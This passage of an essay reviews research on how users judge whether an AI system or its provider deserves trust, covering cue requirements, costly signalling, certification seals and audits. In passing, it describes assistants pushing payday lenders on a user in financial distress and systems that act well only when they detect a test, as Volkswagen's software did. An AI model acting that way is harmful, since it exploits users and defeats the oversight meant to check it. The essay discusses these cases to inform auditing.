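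*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* doesn't extend its idea of warranted trust this far. It treats trust in an AI's developer as trust between people, where a capable and well-meaning person can still let someone down through bad luck, such as catching a cold. That limit is reasonable, but researchers can still change an assistant's instructions and test whether users notice.

Liao and Sundar point out that full tests are expensive and that their results may not apply to other users or situations. But the tests have an advantage over asking people which cues they use, because people may know they should examine a feature and still rarely do so.

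### Where good evidence gets lost

If a cue fails the test, the *Trustworthiness Assessment Model* can help to explain why. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, adapted it from a psychological theory of how people judge one another's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, but people infer it from talkativeness or colourful clothes. In the same way, users infer a system's trustworthiness from cues, and their judgment can be accurate only if the cues meet four requirements:

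| Requirement | What it means | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue goes with the system's real quality | A human-like design, which developers can give to any system |
| Availability | Users can get at the cue | The quality of the training data, which companies often keep private |
| Detection | Users notice the cue | Details of the training data behind a faint link |
| Use | Users interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight | A few personal experiences that count for more than large-scale testing |

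Schlicker and colleagues collected no data to test their theoretical model. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) used the model to study how students and employees viewed their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, but didn't test its mechanisms experimentally.

An experiment on financial advice seems to show a failure of use. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. Some had a human adviser. The others had an AI adviser with no quality assurance, with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), or with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample. It could guarantee, for example, that a customer who dislikes risk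 always gets a low-risk portfolio.

| AI adviser | Trust (1–5) | Felt understanding of the adviser (1–5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The AI advisers differed significantly only in how well people thought they understood them. People who read about the proof thought they knew more about how the adviser worked, so they had probably noticed the information, but they didn't trust the adviser more. Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year for five years, which substantially affected their trust.

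Participants seem to have overreacted to the adviser's result, since one result is weak evidence about an adviser and the story partly attributed this one to the market. It is less clear that they ignored the best evidence. Both forms of assurance came with a caveat, and the certified adviser's description even stated that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. A proof that an adviser respects customers' preferences also doesn't show that it will make them money. And because the money was imaginary, participants had little reason to study the details.

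Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an *accurate* judgment from a *justified* one. A patient who makes sensible use of every available cue can still be wrong if the provider has withheld the one that matters. The patient's judgment is then justified but inaccurate, and the remedy is to publish the missing information rather than to teach the patient to reason more carefully.

Users can also need different things from the same system. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, each want an app that recognises 90% of melanomas. An app that recognises 95% on light skin but 80% on dark skin meets only the first person's standard. A general "trustworthy AI" label would mislead the second person, so Schlicker and colleagues recommend that such labels summarise the standards behind them.

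### What makes a cue hard to fake

None of this helps if the provider is lying. To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar recommend *expensive* cues, an idea they draw from costly signalling theory in evolutionary biology. A cue separates honest providers from dishonest ones only if an honest provider gains more from being trusted than it loses by giving the cue, while a dishonest provider would lose more than it gains.

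A guarantee on a used car can meet both conditions. Suppose buyers pay $1,000 more for a car with a three-year guarantee, and repairs under it cost the dealer an average of $200 for a good car and $3,000 for a bad one. An honest dealer selling good cars gains an average of $800 per guarantee, while a dealer selling bad cars loses $2,000.

A cue can also work if it costs everyone the same amount, as long as honest providers have more to gain from being trusted. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, analyse a case in which the honest party expects repeat business. Suppose an honest provider earns *R* each time a customer uses its app, and the chance of another use is always *δ*. Its expected total is *R* / (1 − *δ*). A dishonest provider takes a larger amount *T* once and then loses the customer. If neither earns anything without the customer's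 trust, a cue that costs *c* separates them when

*R* / (1 − *δ*) > *c* > *T*

For example, suppose an honest symptom checker earns $10 per use, and each use has a 90% chance of leading to another. It earns an average of $100 per customer. A dishonest one that sells a customer $40 of useless pills earns only that $40, because the customer doesn't come back.

| Cost of the cue per customer | Honest provider's profit | Dishonest provider's profit | Who displays it |
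|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $40 | Both |
| $60 | $40 | −$20 | Only the honest provider |
| $120 | −$20 | −$80 | Neither |

Warm wording belongs in the first row, because both providers can easily say "we care about your health." Statements of ethical principles aren't much better. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the people who write them may be completely sincere, but the statements are still weak evidence of what the company will do if nothing holds it to them. An outside audit could belong in the second row.

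But an audit usually has a fixed price. If it costs $600,000, a company with 10,000 customers pays $60 per customer. An honest company with 1,000 customers would have to pay $600, far more than it could earn from each, while a dishonest company with a million customers would pay only 60 cents. So expense alone can exclude small honest companies and admit large dishonest ones. Liao and Sundar recognise the danger to small companies and recommend that each provider choose cues it can afford.

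It is better to make an audit hard for dishonest providers to pass than to make it expensive. Suppose an audit costs $5 per customer, and 95% of honest providers pass but only 10% of dishonest ones do. If customers trust only providers that pass, an honest provider expects to make $90 per customer (0.95 × $100 − $5), and a dishonest one expects to lose $1 (0.10 × $40 − $5). Rosenstock notes that either cost or difficulty of faking can make a signal trustworthy. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows its agility in a way that a slow gazelle can't easily copy, but harmless frogs do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones.

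An outside seal is worth little if its issuer doesn't check carefully. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, his summary of the work, reports that 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. His explanation is that untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek a seal and that lax checks let them get one.

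TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. But the value of a seal depends on how many *bad* applicants fail, which these figures don't show. TRUSTe's standards concerned privacy, while Edelman used website safety ratings from a service he advised, so the two sides may have been measuring somewhat different things. Still, a visitor who took the seal as a sign of a safe site would have been misled.

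Even a good cue can lose its value once it brings rewards. Rosenstock gives the example of a colonial government whose bounty for dead cobras led people to breed cobras. If customers start choosing apps by a fairness score, companies have a reason to raise the score without making their apps fairer.

Costly cues can also be unnecessary. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which some participants could pay to signal that they were trustworthy. Contrary to their main prediction, this option did not raise overall trust, and under some conditions it lowered it. They think this happened because many participants with a selfish incentive to cheat behaved honestly anyway. If most providers are honest and people already trust them, a cue that costs $60 per customer could be largely a waste of money.

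### Why good intent is harder to check than ability

Users can usually check a system's ability by comparing its answers with what turns out to be true. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and a user learns the correct answer after each of 100 uses, the user's estimate of its accuracy will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the truth. More uses make the estimate more precise.

Checking benevolence this way runs into several problems:

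1. Benevolence concerns what a provider aims at, and people can observe only what its system does.
2. Providers with different aims can behave identically while their interests match the user's. If the best jacket for a customer also pays the highest commission, a caring assistant and a greedy one will both recommend it.
3. Such a recommendation therefore provides no evidence about which kind of assistant it is. A customer who thought the two equally likely should still think so after a thousand of them.
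4. Only conflicts of interest can reveal the difference, and they may be rare. Suppose 2 of the 100 uses involve a conflict, and a greedy assistant favours itself in half of such cases. It then has a 25% chance of behaving perfectly throughout.
5. The user may not recognise a conflict, since only the provider may know which products pay a commission.
6. A provider can choose when to take advantage, like a shop that favours its sponsors only on expensive purchases, or change its policy when it needs money.

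A bad recommendation may be an honest mistake even when the provider's interests conflict with the user's, but a pattern of mistakes that always favour the provider would be much more suspicious.

The contrast with ability isn't absolute, since patients may never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a company can replace a good model with a worse one.

Rosenstock argues that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". On this view, nobody can tell a company that means its ethical promises from one that makes them only to please customers and regulators.

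### Audits, incentives and past conduct

People judge one another's intentions without observing them directly, and indirect evidence can be strong. Rosenstock accepts much of this and recommends looking for signs of how a company or system is disposed to act instead of trying to establish what it intends.

Auditors can create conflicts of interest rather than wait for them, for example by sending a shopping assistant requests for which the best product pays no commission. Even if the assistant favoured products that pay commission in only 2% of such cases, an auditor who sent 200 requests would have a 98% chance of catching it at least once. An auditor with enough access could also read the assistant's instructions and the company's contracts with advertisers, which customers never see.

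The philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, which Rosenstock discusses, suggests another test. For Jones, a trustworthy person is competent and treats someone's reliance on them as a compelling reason to act accordingly. An auditor could therefore check whether an assistant gives safer advice once the user explains that a mistake would seriously harm them. The assistants in Maier and colleagues' experiment did badly on a similar test when they promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress.

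A company may behave well only when it knows someone is testing it. Schlicker and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deliberately deceptive evidence. The cars' software reduced emissions when it detected an official test. Auditors of AI systems could guard against this by using ordinary accounts and not announcing their tests.

Incentives are another kind of evidence. Russell Hardin thought people can trust someone who has an interest in taking their interests into account. Rosenstock objects that this requires knowing the other party's motives, which nobody can observe directly. But people can often find out how a company makes its money. A company that charges patients a subscription for its symptom checker and takes no money from drug companies has less reason to make it recommend unnecessary pills, although it may have a reason to keep patients worried enough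 to renew.

Good incentives don't prove benevolence, but patients may not need the company's goodwill unless its circumstances change and cheating them becomes profitable.

Past conduct is most informative when doing the right thing required a sacrifice and the provider didn't expect anyone to judge it by the result. A company that recalled a faulty product before anyone complained gives better evidence than one that did so during an advertising campaign about honesty. *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Székely, 2014) examines whether people try to change the impression their past actions give once they realise that others will use it. In its experiment, people's generosity served as evidence of whether others should trust them.

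All three kinds of evidence are fallible, but they can still discourage deception. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) uses game theory to analyse people who pretend to be something they aren't, and finds that moderately accurate detection can keep such pretence rare even when the stakes are very high. In this model, the amount of pretence depends on how much the targets care about catching it, not on how much the pretenders want to succeed. If the same is true of AI providers, dishonest ones would become more common whenever customers and regulators lost interest in checking.
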